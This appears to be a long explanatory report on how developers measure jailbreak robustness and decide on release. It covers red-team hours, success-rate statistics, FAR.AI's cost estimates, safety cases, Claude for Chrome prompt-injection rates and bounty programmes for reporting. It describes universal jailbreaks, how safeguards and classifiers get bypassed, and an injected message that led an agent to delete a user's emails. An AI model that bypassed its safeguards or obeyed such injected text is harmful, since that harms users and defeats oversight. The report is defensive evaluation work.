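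A classifier's timing also matters in long tasks. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the browser-engine test ExploitBench without any jailbreak, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (more than 99%), but the flag came after an average of 27 turns, when the model had typically already done some work. A tester who counts only blocked runs would miss any of that work an attacker could keep.

### Hours of expert work

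Counting the hours until someone finds a universal jailbreak comes closest to measuring $E(r)$. The main results of 2026 look like this:

| Target | Attackers | Effort | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, weapons questions | Bounty participants | About 1,736 hours | One attack on most of the eight questions, none on all |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
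| GPT-5.6 before release, cyber | AISI | Hours, in some rounds | Universal jailbreak in every round |
| Fable 5 before release, cyber | AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then parts of longer tasks |
| Fable 5 and a similarly protected Opus 4.8, cyber | Bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The GPT-5.5 attack worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to safeguards that have since been replaced. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, and nobody outside the company established how much better the new safeguards were.

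OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 system card that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Fixing a jailbreak therefore doesn't show that the next one will take longer to find, and only a new round of attacks on the repaired system can test that.

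Anthropic's 1,736 hours and AISI's six hours come from tests with different subjects, attackers and standards for success, so they don't show that Anthropic's classifiers are almost 300 times as strong as OpenAI's. Anthropic's total adds up the time of many people, while AISI's figure is how long a skilled team took to succeed. AISI warned that its time on Fable 5 does not measure the model's relative robustness, since its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks, and that the result is not directly comparable with its tests of other models.

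The time needed to break safeguards also varies within a single model. Davies reports that AISI needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. Developers put more work into the areas they consider most dangerous, so the time measured in one area doesn't show how long the others would take.

The attackers' expertise probably matters most. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. AISI's experts got such answers within hours. $E(r)$ is very different for amateurs who copy techniques from the internet and specialists who invent their own, and a developer has to report both values.

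The recorded hours are approximate. Anthropic estimated its 1,736 hours from computer logs, and for one of its earlier systems it relied on participants' own reports of how long they spent. Neither method accounts for testers' prior experience.

### What 198,000 attempts can rule out

Developers often report that testers made a large number of attempts without success. How much this proves depends on a short calculation.

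Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers it gives

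$$\frac{3}{198{,}000} \approx 0.000015 = 0.0015\%$$

The test therefore still allows about 15 successes in a million attempts. A popular model receives far more than a million requests, though only a small share are attacks.

No attack answered all eight questions, but there was one high-risk vulnerability. Counting it raises the upper limit on the success rate to about $4.7/n$, or 24 successes in a million attempts.

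Such small counts also make it hard to compare systems. Cunningham and colleagues report the following for four successive designs:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
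| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system has the lowest rate, with one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in that many attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system may well be an improvement, but this difference is too small to establish it.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but they are not, because attackers learn from their failures. When a classifier blocks one version of an attack, the tester changes it and tries again, so the same person's five-thousandth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first. The rule of three gives an upper bound only on the average success rate during the test, and an attacker who continues after the test ends could exceed it.

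The way testers divide their time therefore affects the result. A large total number of hours can consist entirely of short efforts. If 100 people had shared the 1,736 hours equally, each would have stopped after about 17 hours, but the one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

Learning also makes attempts more alike. If the 198,000 attempts were variations on 1,000 basic ideas, 1,000 would be the better value for $n$, and the upper limit would rise from 0.0015% to 0.3%. Anthropic counts individual requests to the model, and nobody outside the company knows how many separate ideas those requests were based on.

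Results from Cunningham and colleagues show how the rule of three can fail. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the third design without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at about five in a million. But the paper reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The calculation applied only to the bounty participants, not to people with more skill and better equipment.

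Success rates also become much less informative once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because other attackers can copy it instead of searching for their own.

### The price of a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI expressed effort in money to compare different companies' models on one scale. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from published research and public forums. A program drew 1,000 combinations of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

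They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money they worked in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per area and had to succeed on half of them.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests per area, again with a bar of half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the area, and any that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

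The results for the four main models differed enormously.

| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert choice | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | About $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; above $14,200 |

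The ranking is convincing, but the dollar amounts are less reliable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their cost estimate, Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest. FAR.AI has based a proposed minimum standard for safeguards on the same attacks.

For the two weaker models, the headline price is the total that FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker who needs only one would expect to pay:

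$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

This estimate, which allows for many successful attacks being near copies of each other, is $206 for a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same model and area, probably because it uses the simpler division. The same experiment can therefore produce prices that differ by more than a factor of eight.

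The price also depends on the attacker's method. To be reasonably sure that a candidate clears the 75% bar, an attacker has to test it on about 103 requests. Doing this for every candidate would cost an estimated $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. Trying each candidate on eight requests first and dropping the weak ones would cut the estimate to $581. Expertise saves even more, since 77% of the hand-picked combinations were universal in at least one area on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took specialists to build.

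FAR.AI derived the $14,200 figure from the rule of three. Since no candidate worked, a pool of that size probably contains no more than three working candidates, and FAR.AI estimated the cost of searching until it reached one. A larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same safeguards. The figure cannot rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It appears again for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found no universal jailbreak.

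Grading errors may partly explain those biology results. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and had people check 600 of the answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, and in biology they missed a third. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. However, the graders probably miss complete answers less often than borderline ones, and ten jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3 did clear the bar in biology. Still, finding no jailbreaks that clear the bar in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of the real successes.

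The most serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them against every model would have cost too much. It also tested only chat, not tasks in which the model operates other software. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, their time would have cost $3,000, well under $14,200. FAR.AI's result shows that cheap, widely known attacks fail against the best-defended models, but not how much a skilled team would have to spend.

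### How well a jailbroken model still works

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. An attack that forces the model to read and write in a convoluted way leaves it less able to think about the problem, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks. If every effective jailbreak reduced accuracy this much, developers could count the reduction as an extra layer of protection.

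*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested whether the protection lasts as models improve. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of different strengths and gave the models five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

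Jailbreaks reduced the performance of the small model Haiku 4.5 by 33.1% on average, and that of Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, by 7.7%. These losses are relative to each model's original score. In percentage points, Haiku lost 20.4 and Opus 7.1. The main reason for the difference seems to be that stronger models can more easily handle the extra work a jailbreak imposes, which leaves more of their capacity for the question.

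Even 7.7% overstates the protection, because it is the average performance loss across 28 jailbreaks and an attacker needs only the best one. The strongest attack in the set, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers and reduced the three protected models' performance by less than 5%. Many of the others reduced performance more but rarely got past the classifiers, so they raise the average loss even though they are of no use to an attacker.

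A percentage loss also doesn't show how capable the model was originally. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting still scored better on all five tests than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker would therefore do better with a jailbroken Opus 4.6 than with Sonnet 4.5 at full capability.

It is less clear whether this holds for long tasks. Performance fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions about facts, and in a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 40% with a version of Opus 4.6. But according to Penligent, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking. It is safer to conclude, as Zhu and colleagues do, that a developer should not rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

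Davies found that differences in general ability explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. A developer that releases a more capable model with the same safeguards should therefore not count on it being harder to break, and should expect a successful attacker to get more out of it.

### What the safeguards cost harmless users

Any developer can make its safeguards almost unbreakable by blocking nearly everything, so a robustness result means little without its false positive rate. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in most of their tests to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, then compared how well the classifiers resisted attacks.

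They also ran the final system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for the version that Anthropic described in 2025. The new design accounts for only a small part of that sevenfold drop, because the previous-generation design in the 2026 comparison refused only 0.073%. Two of the intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

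The 0.05% rate covers all refusals, and some of the refused requests were presumably real attacks, so false positives must be a smaller share of all traffic. However, the refusal rate can be much higher for the people most affected. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses one biology request in 20.

Fable 5 shows the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be compared with 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover much more ground, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Triggering them also has a milder consequence, since Opus 4.8 answers the request instead. Because the 5% figure covers all users together, it doesn't show that a novelist might use Fable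 for months without noticing the safeguards, while a biologist would get the weaker model for most of a day's work.

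## Using robustness results to decide on release

Once a developer knows how hard its safeguards are to break and how many harmless users they block, it must decide whether the results are good enough to release the model. It can make a new judgment for each model or commit beforehand to a rule such as "no public release if a skilled team finds a universal jailbreak within 1,000 hours".

### Why commit to a rule

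The justification for releasing a model above a capability threshold is that its safeguards block dangerous help, and robustness tests are the main evidence that they do. A developer that would release the model regardless of the test results isn't relying on its safeguards.

A rule also protects the decision from commercial pressure. Just before a launch, a company can easily explain away a bad result by saying that the testers were unusually skilled, the attack was impractical, or a fix is coming. Any of these may be true. But if the company has a published rule about which results would stop a release, which OpenAI did not have for Astra, it must either delay or visibly break that rule.

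Finally, outsiders can check whether a company has followed a specific rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. California's SB-53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own policy, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to achieve a certain result on a certain test is much easier to enforce than a promise of "robust" safeguards. But the fines also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

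### Four objections

A release rule can specify how much effort a model must withstand from people trying to break it. A rule against releasing any breakable model would forbid all releases if experts can break every model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes an effort-based rule for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the developer must verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot discover a universal jailbreak". A model can pass this test and still be breakable. The test also looks more achievable than it once did. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, describes him as having been pessimistic until recently about whether effective defences were possible.

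Developers may also train to the test. If release depends on a fixed list of attacks, a developer can train its safeguards to block those attacks and remain exposed to others. Testers can make this harder, as FAR.AI did by holding some attacks back and using building blocks that combine into more than 100 million attacks, too many to memorise. A developer could still train on the building blocks. That would make its model safer against common attacks, but a pass would then be even weaker evidence of how the model handles a new kind of attack. A good rule therefore also needs testing by people who invent attacks. Clymer and colleagues add that the developer shouldn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, beyond the routine repairs it would make for any jailbreak.

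Strict rules may also hurt defenders, since a developer can pass almost any robustness test by blocking more requests. Anthropic calls cybersecurity particularly challenging for safeguards. One remedy is for the same rule to limit both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, already reports a score for each on its FORTRESS leaderboard. Another remedy, possible under METR's template, is for a developer to give advanced cyber abilities to users whose identity it has checked and send everyone else's offensive cyber requests to a less capable model. This helps defenders who can get verified, but an independent researcher who can't would still get the less capable model for those requests.

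The hardest objection to holding back a model is that if a rival releases an equally capable one with weak safeguards, attackers will use the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy at the time, like OpenAI's, had a clause allowing for this. Anthropic's justification was that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That may be true for each company separately, but if they all reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for everyone. Solving this takes a shared minimum standard that someone outside the companies enforces, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could start by requiring one for the AI systems they buy.

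### Comparing the possible rules

A rule that allows release only if testers find no universal jailbreak is easy to state, but a developer can pass it by searching less. The rule therefore has to specify the minimum hours of testing, the attackers' skill and the definition of "universal". Anthropic's third classifier design withstood bounty participants but not experts, so whether it passed would have depended on who tested it. METR's template requires a search for universal jailbreaks only for chemical and biological weapons. For cyberattacks it calls for identity checks, monitoring and "best-effort" training and filtering.

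A developer can require that attacks cost more than the attackers it is worried about can spend. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, so a rule based on that budget would require a universal jailbreak to cost more than $30,000. FAR.AI's tests of the best-defended models support a cost above $14,200, so showing that a model meets the higher threshold would take a search roughly twice as large. Even then, the result would apply only to that search method, and the price falls sharply once someone publishes a jailbreak or sells it cheaply. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore watches black markets and buys any jailbreak that a novice could afford.

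Timm and colleagues base **FAR.AI's Minimal Standard** on the same kinds of attack as their price estimates. A developer meets the standard if no known or readily discoverable version of these attacks can reliably get its model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI built the standard around defences that other developers already use in their products, so a developer that fails it can't easily call it unrealistic.

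Failing the standard is a good reason to stop a release, because it means that cheap, familiar attacks work on the model. Passing it is a poor reason to approve one, because the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks like those AISI's experts used to break GPT-5.5. The standard also sets the same bar however dangerous the model is, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers it obtained were accurate.

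A **safety case** is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is the only one of these rules that connects the test results to the amount of harm, but it also takes the most work and leaves the most room for judgement.

A developer can combine these approaches. It could refuse to release any model that fails the Minimal Standard, then pay experts to attack the models that pass and use the results as evidence in a safety case.

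### How a safety case turns attacks into a decision

Clymer and colleagues work through the process for a hypothetical assistant that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm.

1. **Set the limit.** The developer turns its acceptable level of risk into a number, $T$, such as expected deaths per year. It also describes the attacker, in this case a novice who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.
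2. **Write the requests.** Specialists compile harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to ask.
3. **Attack the safeguards.** Each member of a red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. It then plots each member's successes against the time spent.
4. **Add the cost of account bans.** Actually banning the testers would waste their time, so the system only tells them when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester worked for ten hours and would have lost two accounts that each take eight hours to replace, the developer records 26 hours.
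5. **Calculate the risk.** The developer combines the curves into the evasion time $E(r)$ and estimates how much risk the release would add. It releases the model only if the result is below $T$.
6. **Continue after release.** The red team keeps attacking for months and searches the internet for other people's jailbreaks. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed $T$, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

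The developer then arranges its evidence under one main claim, that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above $T$. Three further claims support it:

- The only way the model could add that much risk is by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer studied.
- With the safeguards and the response policy in place, the risk along that route stays below $T$.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

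The second claim takes the most work because the developer must show that its test was harder on the safeguards than real attackers would be. The red-teamers need more skill than the novices they stand in for, at least as much information about the safeguards, and large payments for success. They shouldn't own shares in the company, because that would give them a reason to fail. The developer also has to argue that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. It must also show that the risk would stay below $T$ for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, since it allows itself a month to respond.

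This structure makes it easier to see where an argument fails. The first claim, for example, covers only novices. The developer of a model like Astra, which broke out of a current browser without guidance, would struggle to defend that claim because skilled attackers could benefit too.

GovAI points out that there is no agreed way to decide how safeguards should strengthen as models improve, and the structure also addresses this. In a safety case, a more capable model raises the estimated risk, so the safeguards must take attackers longer to bypass if the total is to stay below $T$.

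But a safety case doesn't remove the need for judgement. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the only evidence for several important claims is "expert assessment", including the claims that the requests are representative and that the risk estimates are cautious. If the experts lean towards caution at every step, the final risk estimate may be far too high, and the developer will restrict models that are safe enough.

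The method is also harder to apply where there are many routes to harm, because no list of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks that should be easiest to unlock, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate work. If attackers can't unlock those, they probably can't unlock the rest.

### Combining robustness with repair speed

Under a safety case, a developer may release a model that people will sometimes break, as long as it responds in time. An invented example shows how robustness and repair speed combine. Suppose attackers take an average of $S$ days to find a universal jailbreak, the developer takes $F$ days to fix it, and the attackers then start again. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

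$$\frac{F}{S+F}$$

| Days to find | Days to fix | Share of time with a live jailbreak | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 9% | 33 |
| 15 | 3 | 17% | 61 |
| 30 | 1 | 3% | 12 |

Cutting the repair time from three days to one reduces exposure by about two thirds. To get the same result from robustness alone, the developer would have to make each jailbreak take three times as long to find, or 90 days.

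The example assumes that attackers wait for a repair before they look for the next jailbreak. This assumption makes little difference. If attackers search continuously and succeed at random, once every 30 days on average, at least one jailbreak is live 9.5% of the time. The example also optimistically assumes that attackers don't get faster with practice and that each repair works completely, when a slight variation on a blocked attack may still work.

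The most doubtful assumption is that the developer learns of each jailbreak immediately. If attackers use each one secretly for 20 days before the developer notices, and the repair takes three days, attackers have a working jailbreak for 23 of every 53 days, or 43% of the time. Cutting the repair to one day lowers the figure only to 41%. Hearing about jailbreaks sooner would help far more. The lack of a reliable reporting channel, which is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint, is therefore a weakness in the safeguards themselves.

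Fast repair also can't make up for safeguards that fail within hours. If skilled attackers needed six hours to find each new jailbreak, as AISI did for GPT-5.5, and the developer took 24 hours to fix each one, attackers would have a working jailbreak 80% of the time.

The percentage of time a jailbreak is live also doesn't measure harm. A jailbreak that takes 300 days to find and 30 to fix is live 9% of the time, the same as one that takes 30 days to find and 3 to fix. But a single 30-day window could be long enough for an amateur to finish a project that takes weeks, while three-day windows would keep interrupting it. Three days is still enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit. A release rule that uses this calculation should therefore also limit the longest window, based on how quickly someone could do the harm in question.

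### What the companies' policies leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The results on safeguards show how far the companies were in 2025 from having any of the rules above:

- **Proof that the safeguards are sufficient.** OpenAI scored 25%. This was the highest score, which it shared with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy listed possible ways to test its safeguards but didn't commit the company to using them.
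- **Measurable targets for safeguards.** No company scored above 10%. OpenAI did best at describing in words what safeguards should achieve, with 75%, but it didn't say what test result would be good enough.
- **Outside verification.** OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 led with 25%, and both left it to their own discretion whether to involve outsiders. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.
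- **Stopping when safeguards fall short.** The best score was 50%. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level left open whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

OpenAI's 25% score is therefore evidence of an industry-wide problem rather than unusual carelessness at OpenAI. The scores also involve subjective judgement and measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic, for example, had already published large red-teaming studies of its classifiers. Some policies have changed since the review, and OpenAI now describes safety reviews at several stages before release.

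A useful target in these policies would have to specify the attackers, the number of attempts and what counts as success, as well as a maximum success rate. Stelling and colleagues suggest a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable target, but an attacker who can keep trying would probably still break a model that just meets it.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic tied access to its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to measured attack rates. The extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Its main danger is prompt injection, so its release didn't depend on a capability threshold, but Anthropic still had to decide how much robustness was enough.

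Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases, covering 29 kinds of attack, from before the August 2025 launch. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one of them, a fake message from an employer got Claude to delete the user's emails. The new safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, blocked financial and other high-risk sites, and said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before making the extension more widely available.

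On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic had measured it in autonomous mode, in which Claude takes most actions without asking for approval. By default, users had to approve high-risk actions, which gave them some protection that the test did not include.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and its later announcements give the following sequence.

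| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate reported with the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | None in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5, on a different test |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers (beta) | None in the release notes |
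| 2026 | All paying subscribers (general release) | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models, on a harder test |

The attack rates influenced access. In November, Anthropic said that its improved results had informed the decision to admit all Max subscribers, while warning that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. But it hadn't announced what rate would justify each step, and the tenfold expansion in September came only three weeks after the launch. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was being cautious, but they couldn't hold its decisions to a stated rule.

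The attacker in the November test adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against the older model Sonnet 4, it succeeded 10.7% of the time with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. This drop is better evidence of progress than the fall from 11.2% to 1.4%, because the model and the attacker stayed the same.

By the time Claude in Chrome became generally available, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a replacement with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. With all safeguards on, none of these attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low severity. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel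 is now Claude Cowork* describes some remaining limits: Claude asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, and the extension is off by default for Enterprise customers.

Anthropic also ran the new test on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards it had in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with the 1.4% Anthropic had reported when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The two tests differ in their attacks, grading and model settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if wider access had required a success rate below 2%, the November expansion would have passed on the old test and failed on the new one. A developer that ties access to an attack success rate therefore has to repeat the measurement whenever a better test appears, and decide beforehand whether a worse result would lead it to restrict access again.

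## Receiving a report and confirming the attack

Fast repairs help little if attackers use a jailbreak for weeks before the developer hears of it. Outsiders who find a jailbreak need a safe way to report it and a reason to do so.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic announced one that month with HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive and pay for reports of flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that no other frontier developer offers a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from any security programmes they run.

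| Route | What it accepts | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Universal biology jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal biology jailbreaks, from anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
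| Anthropic, cyber programme on HackerOne | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | No agreement, but Anthropic coordinates the timing of publication |
| Google, feedback inside its products | Complaints about individual answers | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | "Model issues" | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta | No route for jailbreaks | None | Not applicable |

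The paid programmes have a narrow scope. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak and made the programme permanent, but still limits it to biology. In the previous round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The full reward went only to the first person to do this. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) bases payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and gives participants free access to the current model and classifiers for testing.

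OpenAI also has a safety bounty, launched in March, that anyone can enter (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection attacks that work at least half the time but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

These rewards are low for the work involved. OpenAI will now pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an ordinary software flaw, more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). If the participants who spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier design had found a universal jailbreak in the last hour, a $35,000 reward would have come to about $20 an hour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell a jailbreak on the black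 market.

Published response times are hard to apply to jailbreaks. In its security policy, updated in May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But it excludes jailbreaks from the policy's scope and asks researchers to email them to a separate address, so it's unclear whether the deadline covers them. Even if it does, a researcher who writes on Friday evening might hear nothing until Wednesday. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, and OpenAI said in September that it would use a "24/7 rapid-response program" to investigate new findings about Astra, but neither company attached a deadline.

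### Why developers want secrecy, and why critics object

There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, since anyone who reads a published jailbreak can use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) calls for coordinating the publication of ordinary security flaws because early disclosure could harm the company's services, its customers and others. The biology programmes have stricter rules: Anthropic forbids participants to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

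Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept temporary secrecy but object to agreements with no end date, which keep governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them. Such agreements may also stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, in its policy for ordinary flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports.

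The developers have a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of their ordinary security programmes, which are built for faults that an engineer can isolate and repair, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's files. Google has said that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a developer has seen only a few examples. Both sides have some evidence. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report on Fable 5 more than 99% of the time. But after OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI had found on GPT-5.6, AISI still expected to find similar ones. Even if Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, it still needs to know about them.

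Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google offers instead. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it, and receives no acknowledgement. Google warns on its separate form for legal complaints that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. But a researcher who gets no further reply can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or never read the email, and may publish the attack to force a response.

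The essay suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record of a danger could later help prove the company negligent. This motive is plausible, but the essay has no direct evidence that it influenced xAI.

The form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) is open to anyone, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a biological jailbreak safely to a developer. The form predates their essay by several months. Their concern about legal risk is better founded. Anthropic promises not to sue people whose research follows its security policy, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so someone who finds a jailbreak that way can't be sure the promise applies.

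### From the first message to a confirmed attack

Suppose a researcher reports on a Friday evening that a prompt makes a model write working code that exploits a flaw in a web server.

The developer first needs the exact prompts and answers, the model version, the time, the type of account and the number of failed attempts. It should also ask who else knows and whether the researcher plans to publish. Since the report may contain dangerous material, only the people handling it should be able to read it. Acknowledging the report quickly takes little effort, does not commit the developer to a severity rating, and gives the researcher less reason to go public.

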